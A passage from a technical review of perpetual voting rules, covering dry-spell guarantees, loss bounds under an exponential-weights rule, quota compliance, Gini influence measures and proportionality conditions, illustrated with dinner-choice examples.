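1. The voter's load stays at a, because only supporters of a winner take on load.
2. At the start, each of the other n − 1 voters has a load of at least a − 1. Their loads add up to at least (n − 1)(a − 1).
3. Every round adds 1 to this total. After 2n − 1 rounds it is at least (n − 1)(a − 1) + 2n − 1, which equals (n − 1)(a + 1) + 1.
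4. None of these voters can have a load above a + 1, so their total is at most (n − 1)(a + 1).

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so nobody can lose more than 2n − 2 rounds in a row. A voter can lose that many, for example when five friends all want different food and one of them wins the first dinner but loses every later tie. The other four win dinners 2 to 5, which brings everyone's load to 1. They then win the ties at dinners 6 to 9, and the first friend wins again only at dinner 10. That friend has lost eight dinners in a row despite winning two of the ten, which is exactly a proportional share for one of five people.

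Lackner's proof for Reset adds up the weight that winners give up. In round t of a dry spell, the losing voter has a weight of at least t, so the winner's supporters must have a combined weight of at least t. Reset sets those supporters' weights to 0, then adds 1 to every voter's weight. Suppose the other n − 1 voters each start with a weight of 1. Over 2n − 3 rounds they gain (n − 1)(2n − 3) and lose at least 1 + 2 + … + (2n − 3), which is the same amount. Their combined weight is therefore at most n − 1 again, while the losing voter now has at least 2n − 2 and must win the next round. Any extra weight the others had before the dry spell makes no difference, because each of them must win at least once during it and loses the extra weight then.

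With four voters, the longest dry spell under Reset is five rounds. Each cell in this example shows the option a voter approves, with the voter's weight in brackets. Ties go to the option that comes first in the alphabet.

| Round | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a (1) | b (1) | c (1) | d (1) | a |
| 2 | a (1) | b (2) | c (2) | d (2) | b |
| 3 | a (2) | b (1) | c (3) | d (3) | c |
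| 4 | a (3) | b (2) | a (1) | d (4) | a (4 to 4) |
| 5 | a (1) | a (3) | a (1) | d (5) | a (5 to 5) |
| 6 | a (1) | a (1) | a (1) | d (6) | d (6 to 3) |

Voter 4 loses five rounds because the other voters vote in separate groups at first, then vote together just in time to force a tie.

Consensus is harder to analyse because its weights can be negative. A voter who has just won alone may need about n rounds before their ballot counts again, and other voters may have large weights by then. All the weights add up to n, so the positive weights total n plus the absolute value of the negative total. Lackner argues that the negative total cannot fall below about −n²/2, because a single decision creates less than n of negative weight and each negative weight recovers by 1 per round. After roughly n²/4 losses in a row, a voter has more than half of all the positive weight and decides the round alone.

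Lackner did not settle whether Consensus has a guarantee that grows only in proportion to n. The question appears to remain open, since Lackner and Maly still gave the quadratic guarantee in 2023. The 114 for 20 voters is therefore an upper limit, and the true worst case may be much shorter.

### Why a simple count of wins or losses fails

Lackner and Maly prove that every win-based method and every loss-based method has unbounded dry spells. These methods record how many rounds a voter has won or lost, but not when. A run of wins can therefore count against a voter long after it has ended.

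Suppose that for 20 rounds, voter 1 wants a, voter 2 wants b, and voter 3 approves both. Under Perpetual PAV, voters 1 and 2 win ten rounds each and voter 3 wins all 20. After that, voters 1 and 2 both want a, while voter 3 wants only b. Voters 1 and 2 each have a weight of 1/11 and voter 3 has a weight of 1/21, so a wins by 2/11 to 1/21. Voter 3 loses 31 rounds in a row before the scores are level. If the first phase lasts 200 rounds instead of 20, voter 3 loses 301 in a row. Because the losing streak grows with the length of the first phase, no limit on it can depend only on the number of voters.

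Perpetual Unit-Cost has the same problem. After the first 20 rounds, voters 1 and 2 have each lost ten times and have a weight of 11, while voter 3 still has a weight of 1. Voter 3 gains 1 with each loss, so it takes 21 losses to match the others' combined weight of 22. The general proof uses the same set-up for any method in which the weights keep changing. If the weights stop changing, or never change, as under AV, two voters can outvote a third of equal weight in every later round.

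When the dry spell began, voter 3 had twice as many wins as either of the others, which a defender of PAV might use to justify it. But voter 3 got those wins by being easy to please, and they took nothing from the other voters. Perpetual Quota can also leave voter 3 waiting. In the first phase, two of the three voters approve each option, so after 20 rounds voter 3 has 20 wins but a quota of 13⅓, and so its weight is zero. Lackner lists Perpetual Quota and Perpetual Nash among the rules with unbounded dry spells.

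A weighted approval method can limit dry spells if it counts recent wins more heavily than old ones. Lackner and Maly construct such a method, the "Exponential Rule", in their 2021 preprint. A win in round k divides a voter's weight, relative to everyone else's, by 2^(k!), where k! is 1 × 2 × … × k. A win in round 3 divides it by 64, and a win in round 4 by more than 16 million, so the latest win soon matters more than all the earlier ones together. After the first few rounds, every winner has the support of at least one of the voters who have waited longest. The guarantee is only slightly more than n, which for 20 voters is well below Reset's 38. But few groups would accept a rule with such weights, and Lackner and Maly call it "far from intuitive".

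### The cost of a very short wait

No rule can guarantee each of n voters a win in fewer than n rounds. If they all want different things, each round satisfies at most one of them, so at least one voter still hasn't won after n − 1 rounds.

A simple rota called Rotating Dictator achieves this optimum. Voters take turns, and the winner is an option approved by the voter whose turn it is, so nobody loses more than n − 1 rounds in a row. In the dinner example, three of every five turns belong to the friends who want French food, so the rota also produces the proportional result of six French dinners and four Indian ones.

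The rule ignores every ballot except that of the voter whose turn it is. Suppose that voter approves both a and b, while the other four approve only b. If the fixed tie-breaking order puts a first, a wins with one approval, although all five voters approve b. A better rota would let the other four break the tie, but they would still have no say when that voter approves only a.

Lackner and Maly prove in the preprint that any rule with a guarantee of n must sometimes behave in this way. They call a round dictatorial if only one voter approves the winner and everyone else approves some other option in common. With five voters, the proof goes as follows:

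1. In the first five rounds, all the voters want different options. Only one voter can win each round, and nobody may lose five in a row, so each voter wins exactly once. Number them in the order of their wins.
2. By round 6, voter 1 has lost four rounds in a row and must win. Suppose voter 1 wants a and the other four want b. The rule has to choose a.
3. Voter 2 has now lost rounds 3 to 6 and must win round 7, even if the other four again agree on something else.
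4. Voter 3 is in the same position in round 8, and so on without end.

From round 6 on, one voter overrules the other four every time. A rule with a longer guarantee can avoid an endless run of such rounds, but it cannot prevent them entirely. Once a voter has had the longest dry spell the rule allows, they must win the next round even if everyone else agrees on another option. This happens in round 6 of the Reset example, where voter 4 wins against the other three. A group that wants a guarantee for each member has to accept that one person will occasionally overrule everyone else, and a shorter guarantee can make this happen more often.

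Taking turns still has some merits. Borodin and Lueger show that under Serial Dictator, a turn-taking rule, voters never gain by voting dishonestly. The rule also falls short of a proportional guarantee for groups by no more than a fixed number of rounds, however long the sequence. When few options are in contention, a group may not need a rota to get the shortest wait. For rounds in which voters' first choices include at most two different options, Hazon and colleagues give an online rule whose proportional guarantee holds over every stretch of consecutive rounds. For a single voter, this means their first choice wins at least once in any n consecutive rounds.

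### How many rounds can a voter lose in total?

Even a good dry spell guarantee allows a voter to lose most of the time. With five voters, a guarantee of 9 still allows someone to lose eight of every nine rounds. Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer (2025), in *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting*, therefore asked whether an online rule can keep every voter's total losses low. They aimed for sublinear loss, meaning that the share of rounds a voter loses approaches zero as the number of rounds T grows.

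No rule can achieve this when people have a lasting disagreement. If one person always wants pizza and another always wants curry, one of them loses at least half the rounds. Kozachinskiy and colleagues therefore measure how much conflict the ballots contain. A group of voters is in conflict in a round if there is no option that all its members approve. The conflict number C is the largest number of rounds in which any one group of at most m voters is in conflict, where m is the number of options. With two options and no blank ballots, C is the largest number of rounds in which any one pair of voters has no approved option in common. In the dinner example, a friend who wants French food and one who wants Indian food are in conflict at all ten dinners, so C = 10.

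Checking groups of up to m voters, where m is the number of options, is enough to find every conflict. If no option has everyone's approval, each option has at least one voter who rejects it. Picking one such voter for each option gives a group of at most m people who have no approved option in common.

Losses have to grow at least in proportion to C. Suppose that for C rounds, voter 1 rejects only option 1, voter 2 rejects only option 2, and so on up to voter m, while everyone else approves everything. Whichever option wins, one of these m voters loses that round. Together they lose C times, so at least one of them loses at least C/m rounds. If C grows in proportion to T, so do that voter's losses.

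The main result of the paper is that the reverse also holds. If m stays fixed and C grows more slowly than T, a rule can keep everyone's losses sublinear, leaving aside factors that depend on the logarithms of n and C. The results are as follows, with ln for the natural logarithm:

| | General form | Two options and C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Some rule keeps losses below | T^(1 − 1/m) · C^(1/m), times logarithmic factors | √T, times logarithmic factors |
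| The exponential-weights rule keeps losses below | a constant times T^(1 − 1/(m+1)) · (C · m · ln n)^(1/(m+1)) | a constant times T^(2/3) · (2 ln n)^(1/3) |
| In some cases with C = 1, every rule lets someone lose at least | T^(1 − 1/m) / m | √T / 2 |

A case with 20 voters, two options and 100 rounds illustrates the lower bound. The voters are in two groups of ten. In each round, one member of the first group rejects option 1, one member of the second group rejects option 2, and everyone else approves both. Each of the 100 possible pairs across the two groups does this in exactly one round, so no two voters are in conflict more than once. One of the options must win at least 50 rounds. If it is option 1, the ten members of the first group lose at least 50 times in total, so one of them loses at least five times. If it is option 2, the same holds for the second group.

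A low conflict number is hard to meet, especially in a small group. With two options and no blank ballots, every round in which no option pleases everyone puts at least one pair of voters in conflict. Five friends form ten pairs, so if C = 1, meaning each pair conflicts at most once, they can have at most ten such rounds however often they meet. The results are more informative for large groups whose members clash with different people at different times. They offer little to a permanent minority, because C then equals T.

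### The exponential-weights rule

Kozachinskiy and colleagues propose a rule that gives every voter a starting weight of 1 and multiplies it by 1 + ε after each loss, where ε is a small positive number. The rule picks the option that adds least to the total weight. Only the losers' weights grow, so this is the option whose supporters have the largest combined weight. The rule is therefore a loss-based weighted approval method with f(x) = (1 + ε)x.

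It comes from a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of several experts, in which each expert's weight depends on past mistakes. Here, the experts are voters and the mistakes are their losses.

The proof is easiest to follow with m = 2 and C = 1. In round r, voters who reject option 1 hold a share p of the total weight, and voters who reject option 2 hold a share q. The rule picks the option with the smaller share, δᵣ = min(p, q).

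1. The losers' weights grow by a factor of 1 + ε, so the total weight grows by a factor of 1 + εδᵣ. The total starts at n. A voter who has lost D rounds has a weight of (1 + ε)^D, which cannot exceed the total. Taking logarithms shows that D is at most about (ln n)/ε plus the sum of δᵣ over all rounds.
2. Since δᵣ is the smaller of p and q, its square is at most p × q. Suppose someone draws two voters at random, with chances proportional to their weights. Then p × q is the probability that the first rejects option 1 and the second rejects option 2. Any such pair is in conflict.
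3. Each pair is in conflict at most once. If the weights never changed, these probabilities would add up to at most 1 over all the rounds. The weights do change, but slowly. Within about 1/(2ε) rounds, the chance of drawing a given pair changes by a factor of at most e ≈ 2.72, so the probabilities in such a stretch add up to at most e. There are about 2εT stretches, which gives a total of at most about 2eεT.
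4. The sum of the squares of δᵣ is therefore at most about 2eεT. A standard inequality between averages then limits the sum of δᵣ itself to about T√(2eε).
5. Leaving out constant factors, D is at most (ln n)/ε + T√(2ε). A larger ε reduces the first term and increases the second. The two are equal when ε = (ln n / T)^(2/3) / 2^(1/3), and each is then T^(2/3) · (2 ln n)^(1/3).

For more options, the proof draws m voters instead of two, which produces the exponent 1 − 1/(m + 1). The following figures show how the bounds grow when the number of voters is twice the square root of T, as in the example with two groups:

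| Rounds | Voters | Someone must lose at least | Exponential-weights bound, without its constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 5 | 39 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 50 | 1,020 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 24,800 |

The bound falls from 39% of the rounds to 10% and then to about 2.5%. The omitted constant makes the real guarantee weaker, so the bound is not very informative for a sequence of a hundred decisions. It is useful because it shows that the share of lost rounds can approach zero.

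The choice of ε depends on T and C, which the group may not know in advance. If it doesn't know C, it can start by assuming that C = 1. If someone's losses exceed the bound for that value, the group restarts the rule with C = 2, then 4, and so on. The bounds for the successive attempts grow like a geometric series, so their sum is only a constant factor larger than the last one. The same method works for T.

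Since the rule is loss-based, it doesn't limit dry spells when conflict is high. With any fixed ε, a voter who has won many rounds in a row can then lose many in a row to two voters who lost many of those earlier rounds. A group that adopts the rule gives up the unconditional limit on dry spells that Reset, Phragmén or Consensus provides, in return for a limit on total losses that depends on how much its members disagree.

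### Why a small increase works better than none or a very large one

AV corresponds to ε = 0. Kozachinskiy and colleagues show that it can make one voter lose every round even when no two voters conflict more than once. For example, suppose 21 voters choose between pizza and curry in each of ten rounds. Voter 21 always wants only pizza. The other 20 voters form ten pairs, and in each round a different pair wants only curry while the other 18 approve both. Curry wins every round by 20 approvals to 19, so voter 21 always loses. If pizza had won every round, each of the other voters would have lost just once.

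Perpetual Equality is like the exponential-weights rule with a very large ε. It fails because it helps the person who has lost most often, no matter how many others lose as a result. Suppose there are ten voters:

1. Voter 1 wants pizza, voter 2 wants curry, and the others approve both. One of the two must lose, say voter 2. From then on, voter 1 approves both options in every round.
2. Voter 2 now wants pizza, and voters 3 to 10 all want curry. Voter 2 is the only one with a loss, so pizza wins and eight people lose. From then on, voter 2 also approves both options.
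3. Voters 3 to 10 now have one loss each. The same two steps with voters 3 and 4 leave voters 5 to 10 with two losses each.

Every two rounds, each voter still in the dispute loses once more, so after ten rounds someone has lost five times. No pair has been in conflict more than once. In general, a voter can lose half of all rounds this way, both under this rule and under any rule that always satisfies a voter who alone has the most losses. The exponential-weights rule with a small ε would have chosen curry in step 2, because one voter with a weight of 1 + ε cannot outweigh eight voters with a weight of 1 each.

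### A better bound without a practical rule

For two options and C = 1, the exponential-weights bound grows like T^(2/3), while the lower bound grows like √T. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that some rule comes within logarithmic factors of the lower bound, but do not give a practical way to run it.

Their proof treats voting as a game between the rule and an opponent who chooses the ballots. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. Suppose the opponent has a strategy that forces some voter to lose D rounds. In each round, the rule could try to choose an option such that, for every voter who rejects it, some program shorter than about log₂ D bits identifies that round when given the voter's name. There are fewer than D programs that short, so nobody could lose D rounds, and the opponent's strategy would fail.

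At some point, then, no such option can exist. Every option must have an opponent who needs at least about log₂ D bits to identify the round, and these m voters are in conflict with one another. But identifying any round takes only about log₂ T bits, and given a particular group of m voters in conflict, about log₂ C bits are enough, since the group is in conflict at most C times. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove an inequality that combines these facts:

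m · log₂ D ≤ (m − 1) · log₂ T + log₂ C, apart from small terms.

This gives D ≤ T^(1 − 1/m) · C^(1/m), again apart from small terms. The opponent cannot force more losses than this, so some rule must keep losses within this bound. The paper's only method for finding that rule is to work through every possible position in the game, which takes exponential time and memory. No one knows whether the exponential-weights rule, or any other rule that a computer can run efficiently, achieves the same bound.

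## How are fair shares and unequal influence measured?

How often a voter can fairly lose depends on how many others agree with them, so counting losses isn't enough to measure fairness. If French food wins six of the ten dinners, the two friends who want Indian food each lose six times, which is proportional for two people out of five. Six losses would be too many for the three who want French food. Lackner therefore compares each voter's wins with a fair share based on the size of their group. A second measure shows how evenly influence over the results is spread.

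### Support and quota

If 40% of the group share a voter's views on average, that voter should win about 40% of the rounds. Perpetual Quota relies on this idea. In symbols, a voter's support in round t is

suppₜ(i) = (1/n) × the largest number of voters who approve any single option in Aₜ(i).

The count includes voter i. The quota adds up these figures:

quₜ(i) = supp₁(i) + supp₂(i) + … + suppₜ(i).

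After ten dinners, each member of the French camp has a quota of 6 and each member of the Indian camp a quota of 4.

Quotas are more useful when ballots change, because the fair result is then much harder to guess. These are the figures for the four voters from the introduction, for whom AV chose a four times in a row:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support in round 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
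| Support in round 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Support in round 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Support in round 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Quota | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Wins under a, a, a, a | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wins under a, c, a, d | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Nobody can win 1.75 rounds, so quotas have to be rounded. A sequence of winners satisfies perpetual lower quota if every voter wins at least their quota rounded down, and perpetual upper quota if every voter wins at most their quota rounded up. In this example, satisfying both means that every voter wins one or two rounds. AV gives voter 1 too many wins and voter 4 too few, while the sequence a, c, a, d keeps all four voters within the limits.

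### Why no rule can meet every quota

It would be natural to demand that a fair rule always satisfy perpetual lower quota. Lackner proves that this is impossible, even for a rule that sees every ballot in advance:

1. Take T rounds with the same two options, a and b, and 2ᵀ voters, one for each possible string of T letters. Each voter approves the first letter of their string in round 1, the second in round 2, and so on.
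2. In every round, half the voters approve a and half approve b. Everyone's support is therefore 1/2 each time, and everyone's quota is T/2.
3. Whatever the winners are, write them as a string and swap every a for b and every b for a. Some voter has exactly this string and has lost every round.

Suppose four voters choose between a and b in each of two rounds, and their choices are aa, ab, ba and bb. If a wins the first round and b wins the second, the voter who chose ba loses both rounds despite having a quota of 1. With ten rounds and 1,024 voters, one for each possible sequence of choices, one voter loses every round despite having a quota of 5. Another voter wins all ten, so upper quota fails as well.

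In this construction, the distribution of wins is the same no matter who wins each round. With four rounds and 16 voters, one voter always ends up with four wins, four voters with three, six with two, four with one, and one with none. Five voters therefore fall short of their quota of 2 under every rule.

The problem also arises in small groups, not only when the number of voters doubles with each extra round. Suppose that one of the three friends in the French camp starts to approve Indian food as well. Both cuisines now have three supporters, so all five friends have a quota of 6 over ten dinners. The change raises the Indian camp's quota from 4 to 6 without reducing the French camp's. But the two friends who eat only French food and the two who eat only Indian food can never win the same dinner, so meeting their quotas would require 12 dinners, and there are only ten.

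Brill, Israel and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, found the same obstacle with a stricter definition of a fair share. Under their definition, a voter in an election for a three-seat committee can claim two seats only if two thirds of the electorate, including that voter, approve the same two candidates. Suppose that four of 12 voters each approve a separate pair of candidates, and the other eight approve everyone. Nine voters then approve each pair, so each of the four has a valid claim to two seats. But three winners can come from at most three of the pairs, so at least one of the four gets nobody they approve. As in the dinner example, undemanding voters strengthen several incompatible claims at once. Brill and colleagues use larger versions of this example to show that even approximate guarantees are impossible unless the ballots are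 restricted.

*The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) studies rules for ranking batches of items. Under its fairness standard, each voter is entitled to a proportional amount of agreement with the collective ranking, on average over repeated random draws of the items. One rule always meets this standard if the items come from a spherically symmetric distribution, which has no preferred direction. Because the guarantee covers only the average, an unlucky voter can still get less than this amount in a particular run of ten decisions.

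Lackner instead kept the quota and turned the requirement into a score. Lackner and Maly later made it a strict requirement again, but only for closed groups, whose members all vote the same way and approve no option that anyone outside the group approves.

### Quota compliance

Lower quota compliance is the average share of voters who have at least their quota, rounded down:

lower compliance = (1/(nT)) × the sum over rounds t = 1, …, T of the number of voters i with satₜ(i) ≥ ⌊quₜ(i)⌋.

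The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The calculation includes every voter after every round, so a score of 1 means that nobody was ever behind. Upper quota compliance instead counts the voters with satₜ(i) ≤ ⌈quₜ(i)⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

*Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* combines the two:

combined score = lower compliance + upper compliance − 1.

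This is the average share of voters within both limits. The subtraction works because nobody can be both below the lower limit and above the upper one, so each failure reduces exactly one of the two scores.

In the dinner example, it is enough to follow the French camp. Every dinner it doesn't win goes to the Indian camp, so the two camps are always inside or outside their limits together. The table shows how many dinners the French camp should have won so far and how many it has won under three rules:

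| After dinner | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within quota | 0–1 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 4–5 | 5–6 | 6 |
| AV | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Reset | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Consensus | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Under AV, the three members of the French camp exceed their upper limit in all eight rounds from the third dinner on. That makes 24 failures in 50 checks, so upper compliance is 1 − 24/50 = 0.52. The two members of the Indian camp fall below their lower limit in the same eight rounds, so lower compliance is 1 − 16/50 = 0.68. Everyone is within the limits after only two of the ten dinners, so the combined score is 0.20.

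Perpetual Reset alternates between the cuisines. Because the limits are rounded, all five friends stay within them for the first nine dinners. After the tenth, the quotas are exactly 6 and 4, but each cuisine has won five times, so all five friends are outside the limits. Lower compliance is 0.94, upper compliance is 0.96 and the combined score is 0.90. Perpetual Consensus stays within the limits throughout and scores 1 on all three measures.

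A score below 1 can be due to the ballots rather than the rule. In the example with 16 voters and four rounds, lower compliance is about 0.83 under every rule, so that is the best possible score there, though it would be poor in the dinner example. Compliance scores are useful for comparing rules on the same ballots, but comparing scores across different sets of ballots can mislead.

### Influence and the Gini coefficient

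The other measure starts from the winners. Each winning option carries a credit of 1, which the voters who approve it share equally. A voter's influence is their total credit:

inflₜ(i) = the sum of 1/(number of voters who approve wₛ) over all rounds s ≤ t whose winner wₛ voter i approves.

A voter who alone approves the winner of a decision gets an influence of 1 from it, and if all n voters approve the winner, each gets 1/n. If every winner has at least one supporter, the voters' total influence over T decisions is T, so the average per voter is T/n.

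The Gini coefficient, which economists often use for incomes, measures how unequal these totals are. It adds up the differences between all pairs of voters:

Gini influence coefficient = (the sum of |infl(i) − infl(j)| over all ordered pairs i, j) / (2an²), where a is the average influence.

The coefficient is 0 if all voters have the same influence. If one of n voters has all the influence, it is (n − 1)/n, which is 0.8 for five voters and 0.95 for 20.

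After ten dinners, the average influence is 2 and the denominator is 2 × 2 × 25 = 100. There are 12 ordered pairs with one friend from each camp. Under AV, each member of the French camp has an influence of 10/3 and each member of the Indian camp has 0, so the coefficient is 12 × (10/3)/100 = 0.4. Under Reset, each member of the French camp has 5/3 and each member of the smaller Indian camp has 5/2, so the coefficient is 12 × (5/6)/100 = 0.1. Under Consensus, everyone has an influence of 2 (6/3 in the French camp and 4/2 in the Indian camp), so the coefficient is 0.

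Using a Gini coefficient for satisfaction would reverse the ranking of the last two rules. Under Reset, all five friends have five wins, so satisfaction is equal, with a coefficient of 0. Under Consensus, three have six wins and two have four, which gives a coefficient of about 0.09. When each credit is divided by the number of supporters, equality between individuals means proportionality between groups. In *Fairness in Long-Term Participatory Budgeting*, Lackner, Maly and Rey similarly note that when residents vote every year on how to spend a public budget, equal average shares require a group's total to grow with its size.

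Influence can also be interpreted as the resources spent on a voter, rather than the voter's satisfaction. In *Fairness in Participatory Budgeting via Equality of Resources*, Maly, Rey and colleagues (2022) divide the cost of each funded project equally among its supporters and call a voter's total their "share". If every project costs 1, this is the same formula as influence. They took the idea of measuring resources rather than satisfaction from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who distinguished equality of resources from equality of welfare.

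One argument for measuring the money spent on voters' projects, rather than voters' satisfaction, is that satisfaction is hard to estimate when projects differ in size. In 2019, residents of Toulouse voted on a cycling project for 390,000 euros and on birdhouses for 2,000 euros, and it seems unlikely that both would please their supporters equally. A city can at least observe how much it spends. The measure loses most of this advantage in perpetual voting, because every decision carries a credit of 1, whatever is at stake.

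Equal influence is also sometimes impossible. Lackner and colleagues describe two voters who disagree in the first round and agree in every later one. Whoever wins the first round stays one credit ahead, because the two voters split all later credits equally. The Gini coefficient after T rounds is 1/(2T), which falls from 0.5 after one round to 0.05 after ten but never reaches 0. This is a good reason to try to reduce inequality without requiring that it reach zero.

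### How the measures can disagree

Lackner gives two constructions in which quotas and influence lead to opposite conclusions about fairness. Both work for any number of voters, but five friends are enough to illustrate them.

In the first, a different friend wants sushi at each of five dinners while the other four want pizza. If sushi wins every time, each friend wins once, alone, and has an influence of 1, so the Gini coefficient is 0, which means perfect equality. But each friend was part of a majority of four at the other four dinners and has a quota of 4 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 3.4. Each should have won at least three dinners but won only one. Lower compliance over the five dinners is 0.4. With n voters and n rounds, the quota is n − 2 + 2/n, so the gap between each voter's quota and their single win widens as the group grows.

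If pizza had won every time, each friend would have won four dinners and received a quarter of the credit for each. Each friend's influence would again be 1, and the coefficient 0. The total credit is one per round, however many people like the result, so the Gini influence coefficient is the same whether everyone wins once or everyone wins four times.

In the second construction, each friend wants a different cuisine at the first four dinners, and all five want French food at the last. French food wins every time. The friend who always wanted it has an influence of 4.2 and the others have 0.2 each, for a Gini coefficient of 0.64 out of a possible 0.8. With n voters, the coefficient is (n − 1)²/n², or about 0.90 for 20 voters. Yet nobody falls below their lower quota. Everyone's quota is under 1 for the first four dinners, so it rounds down to 0. The last dinner raises it to 1.8, which rounds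 down to 1, and gives everyone a win.

Upper compliance does little to correct this result. With 20 voters and 20 rounds, the favoured voter exceeds their upper limit from the second round on, but that is only 19 failures in 400 checks. Lower compliance is 1, and upper compliance and the combined score are both 0.95, even though the favoured voter's preference has decided every contested round.

The two measures agree when the options never change, each voter always approves the same single option, and there are as many rounds as voters. In this case, everyone has their lower quota at the end exactly when the Gini influence coefficient is 0. A camp of k voters who approve the same option has a quota of k wins. The camps' quotas add up to n, the number of rounds, so they can all be met only if each camp wins exactly its quota, which gives each member an influence of k/k = 1. Conversely, if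 influence is equal, each camp's wins are proportional to its size, and since the wins add up to n, each camp must have exactly its quota. This converse holds only if every winner has at least one supporter, a condition that Lackner leaves unstated.

With five friends and five dinners, only a split of three French and two Indian dinners passes either test. Passing doesn't prove much about a rule, however, because even Rotating Dictator passes, as Lackner and Maly observe.

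The agreement also covers only the final totals. Compliance depends on the order of the winners, whereas the Gini influence coefficient doesn't. If the friends eat French food six times in a row and then Indian food four times, the totals are perfect, but the Indian camp is behind its quota from the third dinner to the eighth:

| Ten dinners | Lower compliance | Upper compliance | Combined score | Gini influence coefficient |
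|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| Reset | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| Six French, then four Indian | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Consensus | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

### Small shortfalls, flexible voters and people left out

Compliance measures how many voters miss their quota, but not by how much. Over ten dinners this does little harm, because Reset still scores far better than AV. Over 100 dinners, AV has the better score for lower compliance, 0.61 against 0.47, even though it gives the Indian camp nothing. AV scores better because the Indian camp has only two members, while Reset keeps all three members of the French camp below their quota from the fourteenth dinner on. The French camp still gets 50 dinners under Reset, against a quota of 60.

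Over 100 dinners, the other scores still favour Reset, though the combined score does so only by 0.11 to 0.02. The Gini influence coefficient stays at 0.1 for Reset and 0.4 for AV because it depends on the size of the differences. This seems a strong reason not to judge a rule by lower compliance alone, particularly over a long sequence, where small deviations can add up.

All these measures can also be misleading when some voters are easy to please. If French and Indian food each win five of the ten dinners, the friend who approves both wins all ten. This friend counts as overrepresented because their quota is only 6, even though their wins take none away from the others. Their influence is 10/3, twice anyone else's, and the Gini coefficient rises to 0.13.

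Yet approving both cuisines adds the same amount to each one's score under any weighted approval method, so this friend's ballots never affected a result. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* describes influence as how decisive a voter's approval was. But the formula considers only how many people approved the winner, and gives each of them the same credit whether or not the result would have changed without them. This is closer to measuring who got an outcome they approved of than who had power over it.

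Finally, all these scores are averages over the group, so they can hide one neglected person in a large group. Suppose 20 voters all want different things in each of 95 rounds. Nineteen of them take turns winning, five times each, and the twentieth never wins. Lower compliance is 0.96, upper compliance 0.99 and the combined score 0.95, while the Gini influence coefficient is only 0.05. A committee looking at these figures would probably conclude that its rule was working well.

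Researchers on related problems therefore report several figures. *Fairness in the Multi-Secretary Problem* (2025) gives the Gini coefficient, average satisfaction, the satisfaction of voters at the 25th percentile and an exclusion ratio. *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) reports the percentage of voters who get something. These additional figures can still miss a single person. In the example with 20 voters, the voter at the 25th percentile has five wins, like everyone who takes a turn, and 95% of the voters get something. The problem is visible in the lowest individual satisfaction, which is 0, and the longest dry spell, which is 95 rounds.

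## Which rules give a fixed group its proportional share?

Lackner and Maly look for guarantees that hold for any set of ballots, rather than relying on average scores. No rule can meet every individual quota, but some rules can guarantee a share of the decisions to a group whose members always vote alike.

The weakest requirement of this kind is simple proportionality, which Lackner introduced. It applies when n voters make decisions over n rounds, the options stay the same, and each voter approves the same single option every round. Each option must win exactly as many rounds as it has supporters. If ten friends go out to dinner ten times, and six always want French food and four always want Indian, they must have six French dinners and four Indian ones.

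AV fails because it chooses French for all ten dinners. Perpetual Reset and Perpetual Equality fail because they alternate between the cuisines and give each five dinners. PAV, Consensus, Phragmén and Perpetual Quota pass for any number of voters and options. Perpetual Quota passes because, with fixed ballots, some group is always behind its quota and only such groups have positive weight, so one of them wins each round. After n rounds all the quotas are whole numbers, so no group has won more than its quota, and none has won less because the wins and the quotas both add up to n.

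### An exact condition for win-based methods

In a win-based method, G(k) is the weight of a voter who has won k rounds, and G(0) is 1. Lackner and Maly prove that the method satisfies simple proportionality if and only if

x · G(x) < (y + 1) · G(y) for all whole numbers x, y ≥ 0.

The left side is the total weight of x voters who have won their x rounds. The right side is the total weight of y + 1 voters who have won only y rounds and are still owed one. The right side must always be larger. If it is, no group can be the first to exceed its share, because some other group would then still be owed a round and would outvote it.

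Perpetual PAV meets the condition because x/(x + 1) is always below 1 and (y + 1)/(y + 1) is always 1. Every method with G(k) = 1/(ck + 1) and c ≥ 1 also meets it. With c = 2, the weights begin 1, 1/3, 1/5. If c is below 1, the weights fall too slowly. With c = 1/2, they begin 1, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5, so three voters who want option a outvote a fourth who wants option b in all four rounds, by 1.2 to 1 in the last.

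The same test applies to Perpetual Nash, whose weight after s ≥ 1 wins is ln((s + 1)/s). This weight is always below 1 when multiplied by s and above 1 when multiplied by s + 1. A voter with no wins has an even larger weight, so Perpetual Nash passes.

### Why counting losses is not enough

No loss-based method satisfies simple proportionality. One example is Perpetual Unit-Cost, in which a voter's weight is 1 plus the number of rounds they have lost. Suppose three of six voters always want a, and one voter each wants b, c and d. Over six rounds, a should win three times and the other options once each. With alphabetical tie-breaking, a wins five times and b once. Even if every tie went against a, it would win four times and d would never win.

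Each loss increases the weight of all three supporters of a, but a lone voter's loss increases only that voter's weight. After two losses, the supporters of a have a total weight of 9, while a voter who has lost the first five rounds has a weight of 6.

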